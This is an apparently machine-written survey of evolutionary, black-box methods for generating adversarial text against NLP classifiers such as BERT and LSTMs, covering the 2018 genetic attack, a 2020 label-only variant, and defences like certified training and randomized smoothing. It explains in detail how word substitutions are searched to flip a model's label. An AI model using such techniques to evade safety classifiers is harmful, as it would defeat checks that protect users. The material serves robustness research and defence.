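# Genetic and multi-objective evolutionary search for black-box adversarial text

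## Black-box adversarial text and the parts of a genetic algorithm

An adversarial text is one edited so that a language model gets it wrong, although a human reader would still give the original answer. Researchers produce such texts to measure a model's robustness, and some add them to the training data to try to make the model more robust. Since 2018, one family of attacks has used evolutionary algorithms to find them. These attacks keep a population of edited texts, send them to the model under attack (the target model), and breed new texts from those that come closest to causing an error.

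*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a sentiment classifier, based on the pre-trained language model BERT, that labels the movie review "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "perfect" is replaced with "spotless", the classifier labels the review negative with 100% confidence.

A changed label is not enough by itself, because some edits ought to change it. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, point to the sentence "this was a good movie": with "bad" in place of "good", a working classifier should switch to negative. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, therefore set two conditions for a valid adversarial text:

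$$F(X_{adv}) \neq F(X), \qquad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{adv}, X) \geq \epsilon$$

Here $F$ is the target model, $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how similar two texts are, and $\epsilon$ is the lowest similarity the attacker accepts. The second condition is a rough substitute for a human reader. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) judged in their survey, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, that automatic similarity measures did not yet closely match human judgement.

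### What the attacker can see

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the target model's parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how fast the model's error grows as each input number changes. For images, gradients are most of what the attacker needs, since the attacker can shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error. Words can't be changed in such small steps, because no word is a hundredth of the way from "terrible" to "horrific". Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that one cannot compute a gradient with respect to the words of a sentence.

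That is slightly too strong. HotFlip encodes each character as a list of zeros with a single one marking which character it is, and takes the gradient with respect to that list. If $J$ is the model's loss, the estimated effect of swapping symbol $a$ for symbol $b$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

so one forward and one backward pass through the network rank every possible swap. In one news item a change from "mood" to "mooP" was enough to turn a 57% vote for "World" into a 95% vote for "Sci/Tech". But the formula is a straight-line estimate of a jump, which can be wrong about any given swap, and it requires the inside of the model.

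A black-box attacker can only send texts to a model and read its output, and each text sent counts as one query. In the score-based setting, which some papers call soft-label, the model returns a probability for each label. In the label-only setting, also known as hard-label or decision-based, it returns only the top label. This difference matters a great deal to a search. If an edit lowers the probability of the correct label from 92% to 70%, a score-based attacker can see that the edit helped, but a label-only attacker sees only that the label has not changed. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, argued that the label-only setting is the realistic one because an attacker cannot count on seeing confidence scores. An attacker can also train a substitute model and try the texts that fool it on the target, but this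 takes a lot of resources and fails if those texts do not fool the target too.

### Substitution as a combinatorial search

Most word-level attacks keep the sentence structure and replace single words. The attacker lists substitutes for each word and looks for a combination that works. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) calculate that a text of $W$ words with $T$ substitutes for each has $(T+1)^W - 1$ edited versions, because each word can either stay or take one of $T$ substitutes, and the unchanged text is excluded. For a 20-word sentence with four synonyms per word, this is $5^{20} - 1$, or about 95 trillion texts. Trying them all at a thousand queries a second would take roughly 3,000 years.

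A limit on the number of changes helps with short texts. If the attacker may change at most four of the 20 words, about 1.3 million versions remain, still far more than anyone would want to send for one sentence. For a 100-word review under the same 20% limit, the number exceeds $10^{32}$. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) therefore splits the attack into two steps, first deciding which substitutes to allow and then searching among the combinations.

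For the first step, many attacks use a word embedding, a table that assigns each word a vector so that words from similar contexts lie close together. But antonyms also appear in similar contexts. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, found "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in a standard embedding. Their method, counter-fitting, pulls the vectors of known synonyms together and pushes those of known antonyms apart, while keeping the rest of the space close to its original shape. Afterwards, the neighbours of "expensive" were words like "costly" and "pricey". Jin and colleagues take up to 50 substitutes per word from these counter-fitted vectors and require a cosine similarity above 0.7. Each word still has a single vector for all its senses, so the list for the "plot" of a film may include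 words for a conspiracy or a piece of land.

Zang and colleagues chose substitutes using sememes, which linguists define as the smallest units of meaning. The HowNet knowledge base annotates over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes, and one word may replace another if they each have a sense with the same sememes. This gives an average of 11 to 14 substitutes per word across three datasets, compared with a little over three from either the thesaurus WordNet or a filtered embedding. For a text with ten replaceable words, increasing the substitutes per word from three to eleven expands the search space from about a million texts to about 62 billion. The quality of the extra words is debatable. For "pie" in "She breaks the pie dish", WordNet lists no synonyms, while HowNet gives cheese, popcorn, ham and dozens more, many of which Zang and colleagues consider appropriate.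 Replacing "pie" with "cheese" preserves the sentence's sentiment label but changes its meaning.

The third source is a masked language model, which learns to fill in a hidden word from its context. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, use BERT to suggest replacements when attacking classifiers that are also versions of BERT. The suggestions suit the sentence but can change its meaning. If "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well. Li and colleagues therefore leave the word visible when they collect BERT's suggestions, and for sentiment tasks they use a dictionary to remove antonyms. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) says that embeddings tend to give true synonyms that may read incoherently, while masked models give coherent text that may have lost the meaning. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) criticizes both methods for not tailoring their suggestions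 to the target model's weaknesses.

The attacker then filters the list of substitutes, whatever its source. Common rules require a substitute to have the same part of speech as the original and protect function words such as "the". Others require a minimum similarity between the whole sentences. With a minimum word similarity of 0.8 and the two word rules above, Ebrahimi and colleagues found only 41 working adversarial texts with one or two changes, 2% of the correctly classified sentences in their test set, even with white-box access. Looser filters let more attacks succeed. Yoo and colleagues ran the same genetic algorithm against the same BERT classifier of Yelp reviews with different word lists. It succeeded on 37.6% of texts with synonym-tuned embeddings and a word-similarity filter, and on 89.3% with HowNet and no such filter. The word lists and their filters account for the whole gap,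 so a high success rate is weak evidence of a good search algorithm unless the allowed substitutes are known.

### The parts of a genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm needs a way to rank candidates but no gradient, and it can work on discrete objects such as words. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives these as the main reasons for using it in black-box attacks. A toy case with made-up probabilities illustrates its parts. Take the nine-word negative review "A dull plot and terrible acting spoil this film", and suppose the target model gives it an 8% probability of being positive. The attacker wants to raise that probability above 50%.

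The population is the set of texts that the algorithm holds at one time, and each round of replacement produces a new generation. Let the first generation consist of four texts with one change each:

| | Text | Fitness: probability of "positive" | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A **tedious** plot and terrible acting spoil this film | 10% | 20% |
| B | A dull plot and **horrific** acting spoil this film | 20% | 40% |
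| C | A dull **storyline** and terrible acting spoil this film | 5% | 10% |
| D | A dull plot and terrible acting **mar** this film | 15% | 30% |

Fitness is the number the search uses to rank texts, here the probability the attacker wants to raise. Selection draws parents from the population, favoring fitter texts. In the table, each text's chance of being drawn is proportional to its fitness. Text C has a lower fitness than the original but keeps a one-in-ten chance, which preserves some variety in case "storyline" works well combined with another word.

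Suppose selection picks B and D. Crossover combines parts of both to make a child. In the simplest version, a coin toss at each position decides which parent's word the child gets. B and D differ at only two positions, so four children are equally likely: a copy of B, a copy of D, the original sentence, or "A dull plot and horrific acting mar this film", which carries both changes. Only the last is progress, and we will suppose it scores 35%.

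Mutation then makes a small change to the child, for instance replacing "film" with "picture", and the score rises to 55%. The target model now classifies the text as positive, so the attack stops. Crossover alone could not have produced this child, because it only recombines words already in the population. A mutation may be random or guided. In a guided mutation, the algorithm tries every substitute for the chosen word and keeps the one that raises fitness most, which takes one query per substitute. With three children per generation and four substitutes per word, even this small population needs twelve queries per generation.

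Elitism means that the best candidate passes into the next generation unchanged. Without it, an unlucky round of coin tosses could lose B. Algorithms differ in how many old texts they keep. Alzantot and colleagues keep only the best one and replace the rest, whereas the general scheme that Dong and colleagues describe pools parents and children and keeps the fittest.

The toy case depends on scores. In the label-only setting, the target model would label all four texts in the table "negative", so they would have equal fitness and selection would be random. Maheshwary and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from a text that the model already misclassifies and using similarity to the original as the fitness.

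### Measuring success and cost

One recurring measure in the experiments is the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds a valid edit that changes the prediction. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 texts correctly and the attack flips 720 of those, the rate is 80%. Some papers instead give the accuracy that remains after the attack, in this case 18%.

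The modification rate is the share of words that the attack changed. It treats all changes alike, so changing "good" to "great" counts the same as changing "good" to "bad". Semantic similarity is meant to capture this difference. An encoder turns the original and modified texts into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. The query count is the number of texts the attacker had to send. Queries are the main resource a black-box attack uses as it runs.

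Jin and colleagues report all of these, or the figures needed to compute them, for their own attack, TextFooler. It ranks words by importance and replaces them one by one, without evolutionary search. The following results are for BERT classifiers on two datasets, with success rates calculated from the accuracy before and after the attack.

| | IMDB movie reviews | AG News items |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 215 | 43 |
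| Accuracy before and after | 90.9%, 13.6% | 94.2%, 12.5% |
| Attack success rate | about 85% | about 87% |
| Modification rate | 6.1% | 22.0% |
| Semantic similarity | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Queries per text | 1,134 | 357 |

The attacks had nearly the same success rate on both datasets. But the news items lost more than a fifth of their words and much of their measured similarity, while attacks on the longer reviews needed three times as many queries.

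*OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) computes the mean modification rate over successful attacks only. This is reasonable, since a failed attack has no final text to measure, but an attack that succeeds only on easy texts can then have a very low modification rate. Neither the modification rate nor the success rate is of much use without the other.

An attack's success rate trades off against the quality of its text. Alzantot and colleagues allowed changes to at most 20% of the words in a movie review and remarked that a higher limit would raise success and lower quality. Zang and colleagues measured this trade-off when they loosened the limits on an embedding-based genetic attack. Against a recurrent network that classified short movie reviews, success rose from 67.7% to 90.3%, while the share of successful texts that human judges said kept their true label fell from 65.5% to 59.5%.

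The usual way to handle the conflict is with thresholds. Chen and colleagues accept a text only if it flips the label, stays under a maximum modification rate, stays above a minimum similarity and arrives within the query budget. The toy attack changed three words out of nine, or 33%, so a 25% limit would reject it. The same limit would treat a text with 24% of its words changed as no worse than one with 5%. Adding measures of success and modification into a single fitness score avoids this sharp cutoff, but someone must then decide in advance how many changed words a given gain in probability is worth.

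NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm from 2002, treats the two numbers as separate objectives. It ranks candidates by dominance: one text dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. It also uses crowding distance to keep the survivors spread out. In the toy case, it would give the same rank to the child with two changes (35% probability, 22% of words) and the child with three (55%, 33%), because each is better on one objective.

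## The first genetic attack on text classifiers (2018)

The first genetic attack on text classifiers had only one objective, whereas NSGA-II can weigh several at once. Alzantot and colleagues introduced the attack in a short paper that became one of the ten most cited from its 2018 conference. They ranked each text by the probability that the target model gave to the target label, which is the label the attacker wanted. For a negative movie review, the target label is "positive". Because it uses these probabilities, the attack works in the score-based setting.

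### How the algorithm edits and breeds texts

A routine named Perturb makes every edit. It takes a text and returns it with one word replaced, in four steps:

1. Perturb draws a word at random, skipping common articles and prepositions. If $n_i$ is the number of neighbours that word $i$ has within a distance of 0.5 in the counter-fitted embedding, the chance of drawing it is $n_i / \sum_j n_j$. Words with many near-synonyms therefore come up often, whether or not they matter to the classifier.
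2. It lists the word's $N$ nearest neighbours and drops any that lie farther away than 0.5.
3. A language model scores how well each neighbour fits between the surrounding words, and Perturb keeps the $K$ best.
4. It sends the $K$ edited texts to the target model and returns the one with the highest probability for the target label.

Only the last step uses queries. The winner need not score higher than the text Perturb started from, so an edit can lower the score.

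The algorithm builds its first generation by calling Perturb $S$ times on the original text. If the fittest text gets the target label, the attack ends. Otherwise that text survives and $S-1$ children replace the rest. The algorithm selects parents in proportion to their fitness and combines them by coin toss (uniform crossover), as in the earlier toy case. It then runs Perturb on every child as a guided mutation.

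This small example, with invented probabilities, shows one generation for a population of four texts and $K = 2$. The target model gives "The slow story bored my whole family" a 6% probability of being "positive". Suppose Perturb draws "bored" and finds the neighbours "wearied", "tired", "drilled" and "jaded". The language model ranks "wearied" and "tired" as the best fits for the sentence. They raise the probability of "positive" to 14% and 11% respectively, so Perturb uses "wearied". Three more calls on the original replace "slow" with "sluggish" (10%), "story" with "tale" (8%) and "family" with "household" (8%). The four scores add up to 40%, so the texts' chances of being drawn as a parent are 35%, 25%, 20% and 20%.

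The text with "wearied" passes on unchanged. Suppose the three children turn out like this:

| Parents | After crossover | Edit by Perturb | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wearied" and "sluggish" | The sluggish story wearied my whole family | "whole" to "entire" | 31% |
| "wearied" and "household" | The slow story bored my whole family | "story" to "tale" | 8% |
| "wearied" twice | The slow story wearied my whole family | "wearied" to "exhausted" | 17% |

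The best score has risen from 14% to 31% because one child inherited both parents' edits and gained a third. The child of "wearied" and "household" inherited neither edit in the coin tosses, and Perturb then turned it into a copy of a text from the old population. Crossover does nothing when the algorithm draws the same parent twice, as it did for another child. In that child, Perturb replaced "wearied", which had itself replaced "bored", with "exhausted", a neighbour of "wearied" but not necessarily of "bored".

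Alzantot and colleagues set $S = 60$, $N = 8$ and $K = 4$ and stopped after $G = 20$ generations. Each new generation requires 59 × 4 = 236 queries if the algorithm reuses Perturb's scores as fitness, so a full run takes a little under 5,000.

### Results on reviews and sentence pairs

One target model was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word. It classified IMDB movie reviews with 90% accuracy, and the experiments used at most 100 words of each review. The other model decided whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither, and was 83% accurate on sentence pairs from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). The attacker could edit only the hypothesis and had to turn "entailment" into "contradiction" or the reverse. Alzantot and colleagues sampled 1,000 reviews and 500 sentence pairs that the models classified correctly. They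 allowed changes to up to 20% of the words in a review and 25% in a hypothesis.

| | IMDB | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack, success rate | 97% | 70% |
| Genetic attack, modification rate | 14.7% | 23% |
| Greedy Perturb, success rate | 52% | not run |
| Greedy Perturb, modification rate | 19% | not run |

A successful attack took an average of 43.5 seconds for a review and 5 seconds for a sentence pair on a single graphics card. In one 40-word review, the attack changed five words. "Terrible acting, terrible plot" became "horrific acting, horrific plot", and the model's prediction went from 78% negative to 59.8% positive. "Horrific" is still clearly negative, and 92.3% of volunteers' responses to such texts gave the original label. But the attack also introduced an ungrammatical phrase into the same review, "the one part I regarded slightly funny". On SNLI, a single swap could be enough.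 Replacing "runner" with "racer" in "A runner wants to head for the finish line" changed the model's answer from entailment (86%) to contradiction (43%, the highest of the three labels).

Alzantot and colleagues attribute the lower success rate on SNLI to the shortness of its sentences. A hypothesis has nine words on average, so the 25% limit allows two changes. With four substitutes for every word, there are 36 texts with one change and 576 with two. An attacker could try all 612 with the queries that three generations of the search use. On sentences this short, most failures probably occur because no allowed substitution works, so a better search would not have helped.

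### Why greedy Perturb is a weak control

Alzantot and colleagues included the greedy baseline, which applies Perturb repeatedly to a single text, "to validate the use of population-based optimization". The genetic attack beat this baseline by 45 percentage points on IMDB, but the two methods differ in many ways besides crossover.

On a 100-word review, the baseline can make about 20 edits at four queries each before it reaches the limit, so it uses around 80 queries, while the genetic attack may use thousands. But the baseline can't undo an edit. If Perturb draws a word that hardly affects the classifier, the edit stays and counts toward the limit, which would explain why the baseline's successful texts had 19% of their words changed. The genetic attack can discard such edits because selection favors texts whose edits helped, and it could do so even if every child were a copy of one parent.

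That variant, with selection and mutation but no crossover, would have been a proper control, as would the best of 60 independent runs of greedy Perturb. Alzantot and colleagues report neither, so the 45-point difference can only be attributed to the combination of a larger budget, selection, and perhaps crossover.

The baseline's weakness is clearer on SNLI. Alzantot et al. did not run it there because, they say, it never succeeds within the limit on changes. Yet one swap was enough in the "runner" example, and 60 independent calls to Perturb on that nine-word sentence would very likely include that swap. The genetic attack makes 60 such calls before any breeding starts.

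### Changed words count only against a limit

Alzantot and colleagues say they aim to minimize the number of modified words, but their fitness function has no term for it. A text with 18 changed words and a 49% score outranks one with three changed words and a 48% score. The number of modified words matters only when it exceeds the limit, in which case the attack counts as a failure.

In the seven-word example, a 20% limit would allow one change. The child with the 31% score has three, so it could become valid again only if later coin tosses restored original words. The algorithm still copies this child into the next generation and draws it most often as a parent.

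What keeps the edits down is mainly that the attack stops early. If two parents have $m_1$ and $m_2$ changed words, their child has on average

$$\frac{m_1 + m_2}{2}$$

before mutation, because a change in one parent survives with probability one half and a position changed in both parents stays changed. Perturb then adds at most one. Without selection, the average text would therefore gain at most one changed word per generation. Selection pushes the number up, since texts with more edits tend to score higher. The attack returns the first text it finds with the target label, and the algorithm has no final step that tries to put original words back. The 14.7% on IMDB is thus a by-product of when the search happened to stop, and some of those edits may have been unnecessary.

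### Training on the attack's own texts

Alzantot and colleagues also tested adversarial training as a defence. They generated 1,000 adversarial texts from IMDB's training reviews, added them to the 25,000 originals and trained a model from scratch. The model classified the added texts with nearly 100% accuracy but was no more robust on the test set. They took this as evidence that the attack's texts are diverse.

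A more mundane explanation is that the added texts made up only 4% of the training set and exploited the old model's weaknesses, while the attack searches for new weaknesses in the retrained model. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) describes a similar experiment with a greedy attack and adversarial texts made from 20% of the training data. In that experiment, retraining made the models less susceptible in almost all cases.

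Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, tested how the number of adversarial training texts and the timing of their generation affect robustness. They measured the share of IMDB reviews that a BERT classifier labelled correctly and that neither TextFooler nor their own backtracking search could flip. This share was 41.2% after ordinary training. Adding one adversarial text per training review, all generated in advance, raised it to 49.0% with TextFooler's texts and 54.3% with their own. Adding eight versions of each review with random substitutions, without any search, gave 60.9%. Generating new adversarial texts against the current model at every training step gave 78.9%, but training took 270 times as long as normal. It also raised accuracy under their version of the 2018 genetic attack, which was not used in training, from 54.1% to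 81.9%.

The 2018 null result was therefore due more to the experiment's setup than to adversarial training itself. Still, training on examples of an attack, however many, does not guarantee that a classifier will withstand adversarial texts that were not generated for training.

### Certified training (2019)

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, wanted such a guarantee against the 2018 attack's substitutions. Their rules allow about $10^{31}$ versions of a typical IMDB review, too many to check one by one. They used interval bound propagation, a method from computer vision, to calculate a range that is sure to contain the model's output for every allowed version.

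The calculation starts with the word vectors. Let $S$ be the set containing a word and its allowed substitutes, and $\phi(w)_j$ the $j$-th coordinate of the vector for word $w$. The smallest and largest values in each coordinate define a box around the whole set:

$$\ell_j = \min_{w \in S} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_j = \max_{w \in S} \phi(w)_j$$

The ranges then pass through the network one operation at a time. For a linear unit with weights $a$ and constant $b$, let $m$ be the midpoints of the input ranges and $r$ their half-widths. The output lies within

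$$a \cdot m + b \;\pm\; |a| \cdot r$$

If a function only rises, as the usual activation functions do, applying it to both ends of the input range gives the output range. The range for a product of two uncertain numbers runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints. If the correct label still scores highest at the worst end of the final range, no allowed substitution can change the prediction, and the text is certified.

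The range can be much too wide. Suppose "terrible" has the vector (1, 2), its only substitute "horrific" has the vector (2, 1), and the model calls a text negative when $x_1 + x_2 - 2.5$ is above zero. Both words score 0.5, so the substitution can't change the label. But the box runs from 1 to 2 in each coordinate, so the formula gives a range of 0.5 ± 1. The lower end, -0.5, comes from the corner (1, 1), where there is no word, but it still prevents the text from being certified. If the vectors were (1.4, 1.6) and (1.6, 1.4), both words would still score 0.5, but the range would shrink to 0.5 ± 0.2 and the text could be certified.

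Certified training pushes the model in this direction. The training loss is

$$(1 - \kappa)\, f + \kappa\, u$$

where $f$ is the ordinary loss, $u$ is the upper bound on the loss over all allowed substitutions, and $\kappa$ sets the balance (0.8 for IMDB). Jia and colleagues started with tiny boxes and widened them during training. They also added a trainable layer that moves the word vectors before the calculation draws the boxes. Without that layer their convolutional network, which looks for patterns in short runs of words, never got beyond 52.2% certified accuracy on development data.

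#### Changes to the genetic attack

A certificate requires a fixed list of allowed texts, which the 2018 attack lacks. The attack looks up neighbours and language-model scores for the text as currently edited, so changing one word can allow or forbid a change to another. It can also replace the same word several times. Jia and colleagues showed how far repeated replacements can lead by linking every word in a 50,000-word vocabulary to its neighbours, then to the neighbours' neighbours, and so on. More than 19,000 words ended up in one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

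They therefore worked out the allowed substitutes once, from the original text, and let the attack replace each word at most once. This also made the attack faster, because the language model no longer had to rescore the candidates at every iteration. They also switched to a faster language model that could use six words of context on either side of the substitute instead of one. They kept the population at 60, raised the number of iterations to 40, and allowed the attack to change any word in the text.

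Later software has altered the attack again. The TextAttack toolkit recommends this faster version over the original, whose language model it describes as very slow, but restores the 20% limit on changed words. The OpenAttack toolkit uses a default population of 20. Results reported for "the genetic attack" in different papers may therefore come from rather different searches.

#### Accuracy with and without certified training

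Jia and colleagues compared certified training with ordinary training and with data augmentation, which added four versions of each training text with random word substitutions. In each cell below, the first number is accuracy under the genetic attack and the second is the share of texts that are both correctly classified and certified.

| Training | IMDB, convolutional network | IMDB, LSTM | SNLI, bag of words |
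|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9%, 0.1% | 6.9%, 0.0% | 40.5%, 2.3% |
| Data augmentation | 35.2%, 0.3% | 33.0%, 0.0% | 68.5%, 7.7% |
| Certified | 75.0%, 74.2% | 64.7%, 63.0% | 75.0%, 72.7% |

The true share of texts whose classification no allowed substitution can change lies between the two numbers, because an attack can miss a substitution that works and a bound can be too conservative. For the convolutional network with certified training, the gap is only 0.8 points, so the genetic attack missed at most eight of 1,000 reviews. This is an unusually direct check on the quality of the search, but the test was easy because the attack either fooled that model by changing a couple of words or failed, so there were few long combinations to find. For the ordinary models, the gap is too wide to show how many texts the attack missed.

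Random augmentation came within seven points of certified training on SNLI but trailed it by 40 points on IMDB. The smaller gap on SNLI is consistent with its short hypotheses, for which a few random samples cover a fair part of the possible edits.

Certified training lowered accuracy on unedited text from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network on IMDB and from 83% to 79% for the bag-of-words model on SNLI. Each pass through the training data also took two to four times as long. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours on the same reviews.

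### Later findings on these defences

The main obstacle has been model size, because each layer can widen the ranges and modern language models have many layers. When *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) applied interval bounds to BERT, the bounds were too loose to use. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews. Part of the looseness comes from the empty corners of the box. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) notes that a model can fail somewhere in the continuous region and still be robust to every real word.

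Long texts cause similar trouble in recurrent networks. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, built an LSTM whose actual state barely moves when its inputs change slightly, but whose calculated range settles at a width of at least 0.94 however small the change. In the gated networks they trained, the ranges became uninformative after a few dozen tokens. Mamba, a newer type of sequence model, updates its memory by multiplying each stored number by a factor that is never negative, and repeating this update adds no looseness to the ranges beyond what arises in computing each step.

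Another weakness is that the defender has to know the attacker's list of synonyms. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) measured how much this matters for SAFER, DNE and ASCC, three defences that train on synonym sets, using BERT on AG News and the greedy attack TextFooler. With the attacker's own list, their accuracy under attack was 46.6%, 44.9% and 39.0%. With a different list, it was 31.8%, 28.7% and 28.2%, compared with 19.1% for a model with no defence. An interval certificate, which none of the three uses, depends on the list even more directly, because it covers only the words inside the box.

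The genetic attack is still used to test new defences. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) trained small networks so that their output changes slowly and smoothly as the word vectors move. On IMDB, their convolutional network kept 83.0% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 76.6% for GBM, an earlier method that limits only the speed of change. By the paper's definition, these figures cover only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. The S-GBT network classified 79.4% of unedited reviews correctly and the GBM network 90.2%, so accuracy under attack across all reviews was about 66% for S-GBT and 69% for GBM. For the recurrent network, S-GBT stays ahead on this measure, at about 76% to 70%. The paper also describes a result of 90.7% on another dataset as "certified robust accuracy", but that figure is the accuracy left after a heuristic search, which cannot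 rule out successful attacks among the texts it did not try.

For large language models, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, consider many traditional certification methods hard to apply, because the models are huge, expensive to run and often closed to inspection. They use randomized smoothing, which needs only the model's answers. In its simplest form for text, the defender hides a random selection of words, asks the model for a label, repeats this many times and takes the majority vote. If each copy of an $n$-word text keeps $s$ words and the attacker has changed $d$, the chance that a copy shows at least one changed word is

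$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}$$

and the attacker can shift a label's share of the vote by no more than that. With 20 words, two of them visible, changing two words shifts the vote by at most 19.5 points, so a two-way classifier is safe if its label wins more than 69.5% of the copies. Against five changed words it needs 94.7%, and against six no majority is large enough. Since the defender can only sample the copies, the guarantee holds with high confidence and not with certainty. Wang and colleagues fill the gaps with synonyms and discard copies whose meaning has drifted, which lets them certify more changes. *Text-CRS* (2023) extends smoothing from substitution to three other kinds of word-level edit.

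Smoothing certificates that allow any replacement do not depend on a synonym list, but they cover few changes. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they cover an average of 2.02 replaced tokens (words or parts of words) for a GPT-4o detector of harmful prompts. The 2018 attack, on a different task, changed about 15 words in a 100-word review.

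## Genetic search when the model returns only a label (2020)

The 2018 attack cannot work as designed when the model returns only a label. Until one of its 60 texts fools the model, they all have the same fitness, so selection is random, as in the toy case. The guided mutation fails too, because it keeps the best of four substitutes and all four get the same score.

Maheshwary and colleagues reversed the search, starting from a misclassified text and working back towards the original. Labels are more informative from this starting point, because most edits to the original text leave its label unchanged. When the attack puts an original word back into a misclassified text, whether the label reverts helps show if the error depends on that word. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) later used these results to keep a running score of each word's importance.

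### The constrained objective

The attack looks for the edited text $X^*$ that solves

$$\max_{X^*} \; S(X, X^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(F(X^*)) = 1$$

where $X$ is the original, $F$ the target model and $S$ the semantic similarity. $C$ equals 1 if the model's label is wrong and 0 if it is right. One can also write this as a single score, $S(X, X^*) + \delta$, with $\delta = 0$ for a misclassified text and $-\infty$ for any other. A text that the model classifies correctly therefore ranks last, however similar it is to the original.

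The similarity comes from a sentence encoder that attackers can run on their own computers. Computing fitness therefore requires no queries, and the attack uses the target model only to check the constraint.

Like the 2018 fitness function, this one has no term for the number of changed words, but that number tends to fall anyway because putting an original word back usually raises similarity.

### From random synonyms to a close match

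**Initialisation.** The attack picks 30% of the positions at random and goes through them one by one, replacing each word with a random synonym from its 50 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embedding, excluding those with a different part of speech. It queries the model after every change and stops when the label flips. If the label has not flipped by the last position, the attack has no starting point.

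**Restoration.** Many of the random word changes are not needed to cause the error. The attack puts each original word back on its own and checks the label. It excludes words whose return would undo the error and sorts the rest by how similar each would make the text to the original. It then restores them cumulatively in that order until the label becomes correct again.

Take the 20-word review "The script is dull and the actors look tired, so even a short film feels like a very long evening". Suppose the label flips to "positive" once "script", "dull", "actors", "tired" and "film" have become "screenplay", "drab", "performers", "weary" and "movie". With invented similarities, the single restorations might look like this:

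| Original word put back | Label | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| actors | positive | 0.90 |
| script | positive | 0.88 |
| tired | positive | 0.86 |
| film | positive | 0.84 |
| dull | negative | not needed |

The attack restores "actors" and then "script". Suppose restoring "tired" as well turns the label back to "negative", although restoring it alone did not. The attack undoes that step and stops, leaving "drab", "weary" and "movie" in the text. It never tries to restore "film", which might have been safe.

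The last stage, genetic search, works only on the positions that are still changed. Mutation at one of these positions first tries the original word and keeps it if the model is still wrong. Otherwise it tries every synonym and, among those that keep the model wrong, takes the one that gives the highest similarity, provided the similarity is no lower than before. In the example, mutation at the third position would bring back "film", and mutation at the second might replace "weary" with a closer synonym of "tired".

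The first generation contains one such mutated text for each changed position. In each later generation, the attack carries over the best text and draws two parents with probability

$$\phi(z_i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the similarity of text $i$. This softmax rule favours good texts only slightly, because similarities lie in a narrow range. A text with a similarity of 0.95 is just 22% more likely to become a parent than one with 0.75. Most of the pressure comes from elsewhere. The attack discards children that no longer fool the model or that are less similar to the original than the best text so far, and mutation never accepts a less similar synonym.

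Uniform crossover produces all the children of a generation from the same two parents. In the first round, the parents differ at no more than two positions, so the only new text crossover can produce is the one that combines both improvements. A search that kept a single text could also reach it by making the two edits in turn.

Maheshwary and colleagues set the population to $K = 30$, ran at most 100 iterations and allowed 25 mutations per position. An average IMDB review has about 13 changed words left after restoration. If every mutation tries the original and 50 synonyms, 25 mutations at each of these positions take more than 16,000 queries. In the published description, the attack filters the synonyms by label before ranking them by similarity. It could avoid many queries by ranking first, which needs no queries, and then querying from the top until a synonym works.

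### Results on BERT

Maheshwary and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset and rejected results with more than 25% of their words changed. They compared their attack with TextFooler, which uses the model's probabilities. Each cell in the last two columns gives accuracy after the attack, then the modification rate.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | TextFooler | Label-only genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
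| IMDB, long movie reviews | 90.0% | 13.6%, 6.1% | 1.1%, 3.13% |
| MR, short movie reviews | 86.0% | 11.5%, 16.7% | 7.4%, 10.7% |
| AG News | 94.2% | 12.5%, 22.0% | 5.8%, 12.2% |
| Yahoo, questions by topic | 79.1% | 18.2%, 17.7% | 8.0%, 4.5% |
| SNLI, sentence pairs | 89.1% | 4.0%, 18.5% | 5.2%, 16.7% |

The new attack surprisingly does better than TextFooler on four of the five datasets, despite having less information. This is probably because TextFooler stops when the label flips and never checks whether its earlier edits are still necessary, while most of the new attack's effort goes into that check. The comparison therefore supports removing unnecessary edits after the label flips, which an attacker with access to probabilities could also do.

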